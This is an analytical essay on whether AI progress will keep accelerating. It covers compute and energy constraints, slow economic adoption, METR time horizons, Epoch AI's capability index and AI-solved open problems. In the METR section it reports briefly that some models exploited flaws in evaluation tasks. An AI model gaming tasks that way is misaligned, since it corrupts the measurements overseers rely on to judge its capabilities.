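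Kaplan's article gives a good example of one driver of AI progress advancing while another stood still. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, so someone tracking only pretraining would have seen a plateau. Yet their scores on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests were 130, 133 and 140, as Radar Digital reported. Kaplan used these scores to illustrate what reinforcement learning can add.

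However, new drivers are cheapest to scale up at the beginning. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a developer can use ten times as much of it and spend only 9% more in total. Once it takes half the budget, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. With the four drivers Todd lists, progress could continue after one method is exhausted, but all four need the same chips, so they can't fully replace one another if chips run short.

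### Why the trend is the default

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked on DeepMind's game-playing systems, defended extrapolation in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025). He compared talk of an AI bubble with the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many politicians and journalists thought a global outbreak unlikely even though the growth in cases already pointed to one. He thought people were repeating the mistake with AI. They see a model make programming errors and decide it will never program well, even though a few years earlier a model that could program at all was science fiction. Or they chat with two successive models, notice little difference and conclude that progress is over. Schrittwieser preferred to extend measured trends, chiefly the length of the tasks that models can complete.

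His employer benefits when people believe in rapid progress, but anyone could check the measurements he used. The comparison with Covid-19 both supports and weakens his case. It shows that a large change can be only weeks away while the numbers are still small, although epidemics are also standard examples of S-curves. Extending the trend was excellent advice in March 2020, but it would have given absurd results by that summer, because 100,000 cases doubling every three days would exceed the world's population in about seven weeks.

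Extrapolators also point to mistaken claims that AI progress had reached a plateau. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In November 2024, Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Sutskever may well have been right about pretraining, but the broader trend continued because developers found other ways to improve the models.

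How much should that survival count? Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance that a run of successes will continue, gives a crude answer. If a trend has held for n years and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it holds for k more is

(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

For a trend that has held for six years, such as the growth in training compute since 2020, the chance that it continues is 88% for one more year, 64% for four more and 33% for fourteen more. These estimates are probably too high, since people rarely chart trends that ended early. Because the chance falls over time, someone can sensibly bet that the trend will hold next year but refuse to bet that it will last until 2040.

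Another argument is that people who ignore the trend predictably underestimate future progress. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites the physicist Albert Bartlett's complaint that humans do not understand the exponential function. People tend to expect change to follow a straight line, although each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. Todd similarly admits that he had not fully appreciated that, on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

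It is also possible to extrapolate too far. O'Neill and colleagues note that the difficulty of tasks that models can complete, measured by their length, has been doubling every seven months. From this they infer that AI becomes more than three times as capable each year and will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. But a model that can finish a three-hour job is not obviously three times as capable as one that can finish a one-hour job. They also add that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

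In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that trends in compute and investment have real predictive value, as do scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's training resources and its performance. But they also find that too few long-range forecasts have come due for anyone to know how reliable the methods are.

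### When the inputs run out

None of these inputs can keep growing at its present rate for long, and capability has risen much more slowly than they have. Since reasoning models appeared in 2024, the best models have gained a steady 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, while compute has grown exponentially. If each further gain requires multiplying the inputs again, progress will slow when their growth slows.

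Training time is likely to hit a limit first. Epoch AI estimates that developers have lengthened frontier training runs about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, runs would reach that length around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from 2025 to 2029. Unless developers compensated, for example by using more chips at once, training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 / 1.4) instead of fivefold.

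The growth in Anthropic's spending on compute will almost certainly have to slow before 2030. Epoch AI estimates that this spending has been growing fourfold a year and reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Three more years of that growth would take it to about $2.6 trillion, and a fourth would take it past $10 trillion, roughly a third of what the US economy now produces in a year. It is hard to imagine one company spending on that scale.

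Chip supply leaves more room for growth. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. Once training runs can't be made any longer, their compute can keep growing at the same pace only if their share of the world's chips doubles every year. If the largest run used 1% of the world's AI computing power, its successors would need all of it within seven years. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

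Electricity is probably a tighter constraint than chip production. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024) estimated that power supplies would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, while chip production would allow about 9 × 10²⁹. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach the power limit in 2029. It is harder to judge when a shortage of text would limit training. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) projected that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, but they can also train on images, video and model-generated text.

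These estimates roughly agree with Epoch AI's view that the main trends can continue through 2030, but they give much less support for extending them to 2035.

### Whether efficiency can take over

Extrapolators reply that better algorithms can make up for slower growth in the other inputs. If compute slowed to the growth rate of chip supply, 2.5-fold a year, while efficiency kept improving sixfold, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year instead of 30-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is only a fifth slower. Even if compute stopped growing altogether, effective compute would still grow sixfold a year, slightly more than half the original pace on the same scale.

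That calculation wrongly treats efficiency as independent of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a method saves 10% at one scale and makes training four times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. Some apparent algorithmic progress therefore depends on growth in compute, and would stop if compute stopped growing. Davidson guesses that AI companies' own measurements avoid most of this problem, because they probably compare algorithms every few months, when scale has changed little. An estimate based on models released years apart seems more prone to it.

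Efficiency estimates also cover only capabilities that some model already has. A developer who wants to reproduce last year's best model knows that it can be done and can often train a smaller model on the larger one's answers. Developers trying to reach a capability for the first time have neither advantage, so a sixfold annual saving on existing capabilities does not guarantee equally fast progress towards new ones.

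Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms in the first place, because they have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, halving the compute available for experiments slows software progress by 27%, even if the amount of research labour stays the same. With compute fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much research labour. Companies could hardly keep hiring that fast, so the reply depends heavily on how much of the work AI can do.

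## The case that capability can race ahead of use

Somebody could accept every growth rate quoted so far and still expect the economy to change slowly. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They think AI will matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but they expect its main economic effects to take decades. They call AI "normal" because they think people will adopt it through the same slow process as earlier technologies and can stay in control of it.

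In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they explain that this timetable doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They found it strange that readers adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them, and wrote that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone abandon it. Most news about AI therefore can't undermine their position, but testing it requires evidence about use rather than benchmark scores.

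### Four steps from a model to the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on research into general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use. Steam power changed production across the economy, while a better bread oven, an example from Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), helps bakers. A general-purpose technology affects the economy only after people have turned it into products and learned to work with them. The table follows Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, from a World Bank conference.

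| Step | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation, or building products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much faster people work | Unreliability, the "last mile" of fitting a real job, and the need to learn from users |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
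| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Most forecasters who extrapolate trends look at the first step. Narayanan argues that developers have already taken what they can from the internet, so AI must now learn by doing. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes how researchers would then need feedback from the later steps to advance the early ones. It contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory. If the early steps depend on the later ones as much as Narayanan and Kapoor think, slow adoption would also slow invention. This part of their argument has weakened, because AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics without feedback from customers. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan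 (2026) accepts that AI does much better on tasks whose answers can be verified.

The second step depends heavily on reliability, which can be missing from a benchmark score. Suppose an agent processes 70% of a firm's invoices correctly. If it always succeeds on the same kinds of invoice, the firm can give it those and have staff process the rest. But if it has a 30% chance of failing on any invoice, somebody has to check them all. Narayanan says none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases. The team measured consistency and several other aspects of reliability in models released over about two years. Accuracy rose steeply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

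At the third step, people have to find out what a product is good for. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence of slow adoption, but they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. This suggests that a better product can suddenly remove the need for users to learn how to use it.

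Adaptation is harder to speed up because it often requires many people to change together. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone involved can see the problems with not replacing it.

### Forty years of electric motors

The standard historical comparison is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power companies opened central stations in the early 1880s. In 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and their share passed half only around 1920. Manufacturing productivity surged in the decade that followed.

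Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. The motor turned the same overhead shaft, and machines still had to stand where belts from the shaft could reach them. This saved some fuel but little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Firms could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. But they had to redesign factories and retrain workers first, and many waited until the old plant wore out.

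Narayanan compares the first electric motors with today's attempts to put AI into an existing business as a "drop-in replacement". The comparison is a good argument that reorganisation can matter more than the invention itself, but a weaker guide to how long reorganisation takes. Electrification required power stations, wiring and new buildings, while most offices already have the computers and connections that AI needs. David wrote his paper to explain why computers had not yet shown up in productivity figures. US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor, compared with a lag of 40 years for electrification.

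### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks also separates invention from use, and in August 2026 he estimated how long each stage takes. He allows ten to twenty years for research. Hype follows and spreads much faster. Brooks noticed that the phrase "AI agents" went from nothing in mid-2025 to appearing on almost every San Francisco bus that carried an AI advertisement. He expects deployment at scale to typically take 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware such as self-driving cars. Reshaping an economy, by his estimate, takes more than 50 years of deployment at scale.

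Brooks thinks people make bad predictions because they mix up these scales. Once a technology works in the laboratory, researchers find major improvements about every six months, and onlookers assume that businesses will change at the same pace. His explanation is useful, but his numbers are less reliable.

Neural networks took far longer than Brooks's first scale allows. A standard artificial neuron emerged only in 1960, 17 years after the first model, and he counts sixty years of research in total, three times the top of his range. He does say that some ideas take much longer, but that exception makes the range of little use for predicting how long any particular idea will take.

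His main example of slow software is the operating system Unix. Bell Labs began developing it in 1969, and commercial versions were on sale 15 years later. Linux, a free version, followed in 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Microsoft is an odd company to measure by, since it sold a competing system and had good reason to be late. Switching operating systems is also unusually difficult, because a firm's other programs have to run on the new one.

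ChatGPT spread much faster. OpenAI released it in November 2022 and reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Brooks uses "deployment at scale" to mean both getting a program to a large share of its possible users and businesses rebuilding their work around it. ChatGPT reached a large share of its possible users in less than four years, compared with Brooks's 20, but his 20 years could still prove right for businesses rebuilding their work.

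Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". They criticise a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, far faster than Netflix or Facebook. Neither comparison is fair, because Netflix charged a subscription and Facebook was of little use until one's friends joined. But they also suggested that ChatGPT's growth had slowed sharply once curious people had tried it, since the number of users had only doubled to 200 million a year later. Within weeks of their guide's publication, Tech.eu reported in *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (October 2025) that the number had since quadrupled.

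Brooks himself notes that extra copies of software cost nothing to make if the machines to run them already exist, which is a specific reason for software to spread faster now than in 1969. But when a reader suggested that adoption cycles were getting shorter, he replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake in all of his examples, and he accused the reader of wanting to live in a special time. Neither reply addresses whether adoption cycles are getting shorter.

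### Timing programmers with and without AI

Programmers adopted AI early, so their work offers the best evidence of whether capable models make workers more productive. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. The developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI had made them faster. Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them therefore deserve some suspicion.

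The result described early-2025 tools, and METR (2026) tried to update it with a second trial that began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

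Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a developer submits nine ten-hour tasks, on which AI saves 4% of the time, and holds back one 20-hour task that AI would do in two hours. The trial would record a saving of 4%, but the saving across all ten tasks would be 21.6 hours out of 110, or about 20%.

Bowley is right to warn against reading the update as proof of an 18% gain, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration" from more recent models. The first trial is now a poor basis for saying that AI slows programmers down, though it is still a good reason to measure the effect instead of asking programmers about it. More recently, Epoch AI examined the public code for OpenAI's programming tool Codex. It estimated that, on a small but growing share of working days, individual contributors produced work that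 would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models made this estimate by judging the finished code, and it covers one project at a company that builds the tools.

### Why faster coding need not mean much more software

Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that somebody can answer for. He puts the middle part at perhaps a third of the work before AI. If AI makes that third s times as fast and nothing else changes, the time for a whole project falls to

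2/3 + 1/(3s)

of what it was. Coding ten times as fast would cut the total by 30%, so the same team could finish 43% more projects. Even instant coding would raise output by only half. Narayanan adds that deciding and delivering may even take longer, because there is more code to plan and check.

This calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they can do more of whatever has become easier, such as building prototypes that previously weren't worth the effort. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, where staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and the estimate assumes that the code is as good as before. If the estimate is even roughly right, the limit of one half doesn't apply inside a company that has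 reorganised its work around AI.

Making work cheaper can also increase demand for it. Narayanan says machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

### Wide but shallow use

Surveys show that many workplaces use AI, but usually for a small part of the work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of US workers and found that they used AI in many occupations and tasks, but that in most of these, fewer than half of the workers used it. People with very similar jobs therefore often make different choices about using AI, which suggests that the models' abilities are not the only limit on use.

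Adoption by firms looks slower still. According to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function in late 2025 and early 2026. Larger firms were more likely to use it, so the figure was higher, at 32%, when weighted by employment. Two-thirds of adopters mainly used AI to help with tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it.

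Revenue is more impressive, because paying customers presumably expect something for their money. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026. No earlier office software grew nearly as fast. But US employers pay their workers more than $15 trillion a year, so even if all of that revenue came from American businesses, it would be well under 1% of the wage bill.

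A rough calculation shows why productivity figures can't yet settle whether AI is progressing rapidly. According to Narayanan's slides, Americans used generative AI for an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply a 25% gain in each hour that involves AI. Todd puts the share of work tasks done with AI at 5.7% at the end of 2025. If the share of hours is similar, the same 25% gain would raise total productivity by about 1.4%, or less than half a percentage point a year since ChatGPT appeared.

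The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. That was at the low end of the range for the past two years, which counts against the expectation that an AI boom would be visible by now. But productivity growth often moves by half a point for reasons unrelated to AI, so AI could still have made a real contribution. Total economic growth is an even worse guide, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not it helps anyone work better.

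### Jobs

Employment figures are less reassuring than they were in spring 2026. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* cited the writer Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers but accepted that the labour market looked normal. In November, unemployment was still only 4.0%, but employers had almost stopped adding staff, and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026).

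Employment looks weakest in office work. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculated that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers name AI as a possible cause, but AI can hardly explain the start of the decline, when ChatGPT was five months old and few firms had done more than experiment with it.

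*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) measures a firm's exposure to AI agents by how closely its share price moves with weekly use of agents, then tracks its job postings in a collection of 34.8 million. Firms one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.20% lower over nine. After Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable programming agent, the six-month difference was 4.73%. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs, with no significant effect on senior ones.

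A share price can move with AI use for many reasons, including investors' general enthusiasm for technology, so the exposure measure may pick up firms that would have hired less anyway. But Tsyvinski found that the measure matched what firms said about AI in filings and earnings calls. Exposure to AI use in general had no significant effect once the study accounted for agents. If the finding holds up, some employers began adjusting within months of a new capability, much sooner than one would expect from the electrification story.

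### Hiring an AI instead of installing one

Critics reply that AI may eventually avoid the slow steps altogether. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. The post suggests that developers could achieve this by paying people to record themselves doing a job, then training AI on the recordings. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that AI would not be continuous with earlier inventions just because its effects were gradual at first.

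A firm can take on a remote employee without redesigning the business. It provides an account, some documents and a manager, and the employee works out the rest. An AI system that could start work in the same way would need much less of the reorganisation that slowed the adoption of electric motors. Unlike a motor, a capable agent might also help plan the new way of working. Start-ups could build around AI from the beginning and take customers from firms that were slow to change.

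Narayanan answers that many obstacles lie outside the model. Professionals rely on unwritten knowledge, regulation often bars machines from doing the work, and clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years however quickly an AI designs the drug. He expects these barriers to come down over a couple of decades, even if models stop improving.

That is convincing for medicine and law, but less so for marketing or customer support, where few rules limit the use of AI. Reliability and unwritten knowledge are also partly limits on capability, so they can't limit the use of a system that matches a competent employee. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, most likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

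### What would tell the two views apart

More users and higher revenue fit both views, which differ more clearly on which firms should gain first. If adaptation is the bottleneck, output per worker should rise mainly in new firms and in old ones that have reorganised. Firms that change nothing else should also gain, within a year or two of each better model, if AI can simply take over a job. Researchers could test this by linking surveys of firms' AI use to their output and payroll records.

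Another useful measure is how much work AI finishes without anyone checking it. Narayanan expects collaboration to beat automation for now, with people moving into specifying and supervising the work. A steady rise in unchecked AI work would be evidence against his view, as would a fall in senior job postings like the one Tsyvinski found in junior postings.

For the economy as a whole, the clearest sign would be several years of productivity growth well above the dot-com era's roughly 3% a year, in industries that use AI as well as those that build it. An answer may take less than the 40 years that factories took. If the share of work tasks done with AI doubled every two years from Todd's 5.7%, it would pass half in early 2032, less than ten years after ChatGPT's release.

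## What measurements of AI progress show and miss

Economic statistics may take years to show how much AI changes the way people work. Tests of the models give results sooner, but they measure only how well the models perform. The most influential measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It rates a model by how long skilled people need to do the tasks it can complete.

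### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that they have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean (an average taken on a logarithmic scale) of the times taken by those who succeeded. If nobody finished or tried a task, a researcher estimates its length. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault.

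Each model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task. METR (2026) gives the formula in a post on its modelling assumptions:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length. METR chooses h and β separately for each model so that the curve matches that model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

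For example, METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two numbers imply that β is about 0.81, and the formula then gives a success rate for any length of task.

| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
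| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work before it fails. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. GPT-5 also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

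The people METR timed were also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025, METR first estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes and that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR updated its estimates in January 2026 in *Time Horizon 1.1*, using 228 tasks instead of 170. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the work again in November with much longer tasks, some of them open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks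 that take a person about a working week.

| Published | Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models since 2019 | 7 months | × 3.3 |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023 | 4.3 months | × 6.9 |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024 | 2.9 months | × 17 |
| November 2026 | Longer tasks added | 3.6 months | × 10 |

Some of the speed-up between the first two rows comes from the change of tasks. With the January suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. But the old suite also showed faster growth in recent years, with a doubling time of 5.4 months for models since 2023 and 3.6 months for models since 2024. The growth rate seems to have risen around 2024, which is acceleration in the strict sense. There is no clear sign that it has risen again since, though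 the different tasks make the comparison imprecise.

METR's time horizon estimates have become less certain as models have become more capable. Its January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, it was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that she did not take the specific number literally. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on what the model could do.

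These intervals are wide because METR had few tasks that the best models failed, and because it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The November suite has longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates too. Researchers could not reliably score some 2026 results because models had exploited flaws in the tasks.

### Uncertain lengths, steadier growth

Statistical choices can change a model's estimated time horizon by hours. In March 2026, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this assumed better performance than the model's real results. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only with a shallow curve, which reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions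 or solutions are public, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of those tasks. METR suspects that the difference mostly reflects the small number of long tasks, which gives success on a few of them a large effect on the estimate.

Human completion times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis published in late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through to the final results and accounted for people's failed attempts. If the human times were systematically off by as much as the spread between individuals, the horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. Including failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

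If METR's times are all too long by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and correcting the error moves the line on a logarithmic chart down without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error depends on the length of the task. Suppose a task that METR records as ten times as long as another would really take an average professional twenty times as long. The doubling time would then shrink from 3.6 months to about 2.8. ErnestScribbler could not rule out this kind of error, because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the chart understates the growth.

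Another possible distortion works in the opposite direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

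That probably made progress look too fast in 2023 and 2024, when models crossed this easy stretch. In METR's January estimates, the horizon rose from less than 4 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The easy stretch can't explain the later rise from one hour to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, because all of it happened beyond that stretch. That rise took a year, a doubling every 3.3 months. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time over that year was about five months.

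METR uses an exponential trend because it fitted the data better than the alternatives METR considered, including an S-curve. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. The evidence supports the claim that the horizon has been doubling every few months much better than the claim that AI can now do a week of somebody's work.

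### An index built from many tests

Epoch AI's capabilities index does not rely on timing people. Scores on an ordinary benchmark stop distinguishing between good models once they are all close to 100%, and Epoch AI points out that they also don't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one when both score 0%.

The index combines many benchmarks with a formula much like METR's:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

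C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI estimates all three together. If some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, and every model tested on either can go on the same scale.

Because the index does not measure how long tasks take people, a point on it has no everyday meaning. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since 2024. At METR's latest pace, the time horizon doubles 3.3 times a year, so each doubling corresponds to roughly four points. A straight line on the index and an exponential rise in task length can therefore describe the same progress.

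The index partly shares a weakness with METR's measure. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including the index, but this finding came mostly from programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that AI companies have deliberately targeted both fields, and that a computer can easily check the answers in both. That makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, which needs a reliable way to decide what to reward. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without external tools, and it showed no clear speed-up. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed one.

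### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Researchers can also measure progress by how well a model predicts text, which it learns to do in the first stage of training. This doesn't require anyone to choose tasks, time people or mark answers. The model's loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the piece of text that came next. A model that gave the right piece a probability of 25% every time would have a loss of 1.39. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69.

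In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which includes a record of its models' loss over time on OpenAI code that the models had not seen. METR used this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

Standard scaling laws would lead one to expect a slowdown. They take the form

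loss = E + A / C^α

where C is now training compute, E is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text, and A and α are constants. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the floor. If that distance starts at 1, it shrinks to 0.8, then 0.64, then about 0.51. The improvements are 0.2, 0.16 and 0.13, so each one is smaller than the last even though compute is growing exponentially. A sevenfold speed-up suggests that OpenAI found much better methods, increased its compute far faster than before, or both.

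This is one of the strongest pieces of evidence for recent acceleration because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning or benchmark design. But it comes from one company and covers less than a year of the faster trend. Code is also an unusually regular kind of text. Kaplan argues that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable, and his comparison of three Claude Sonnet models illustrates the second problem.

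### Problems that nobody had solved

People can dismiss a high benchmark score by arguing that the answers leaked into the training data or that the tasks were too easy. Neither objection works if an AI system solves a famous open problem.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, called the two big open problems in optimization. The first concerns linear programming, which firms use to plan activities such as deliveries and production when every constraint is a simple sum. The AI found an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The second solution disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Lean, a program that checks every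 step of a proof, accepted the disproof. In the same month, AI contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

These problems had no existing answers that could have leaked, and mathematicians had chosen them long before anyone built a language model. Mathematicians had also worked on them for decades, so the problems were clearly hard for people. These results are very difficult to reconcile with the claim that current models only repeat what they have read.

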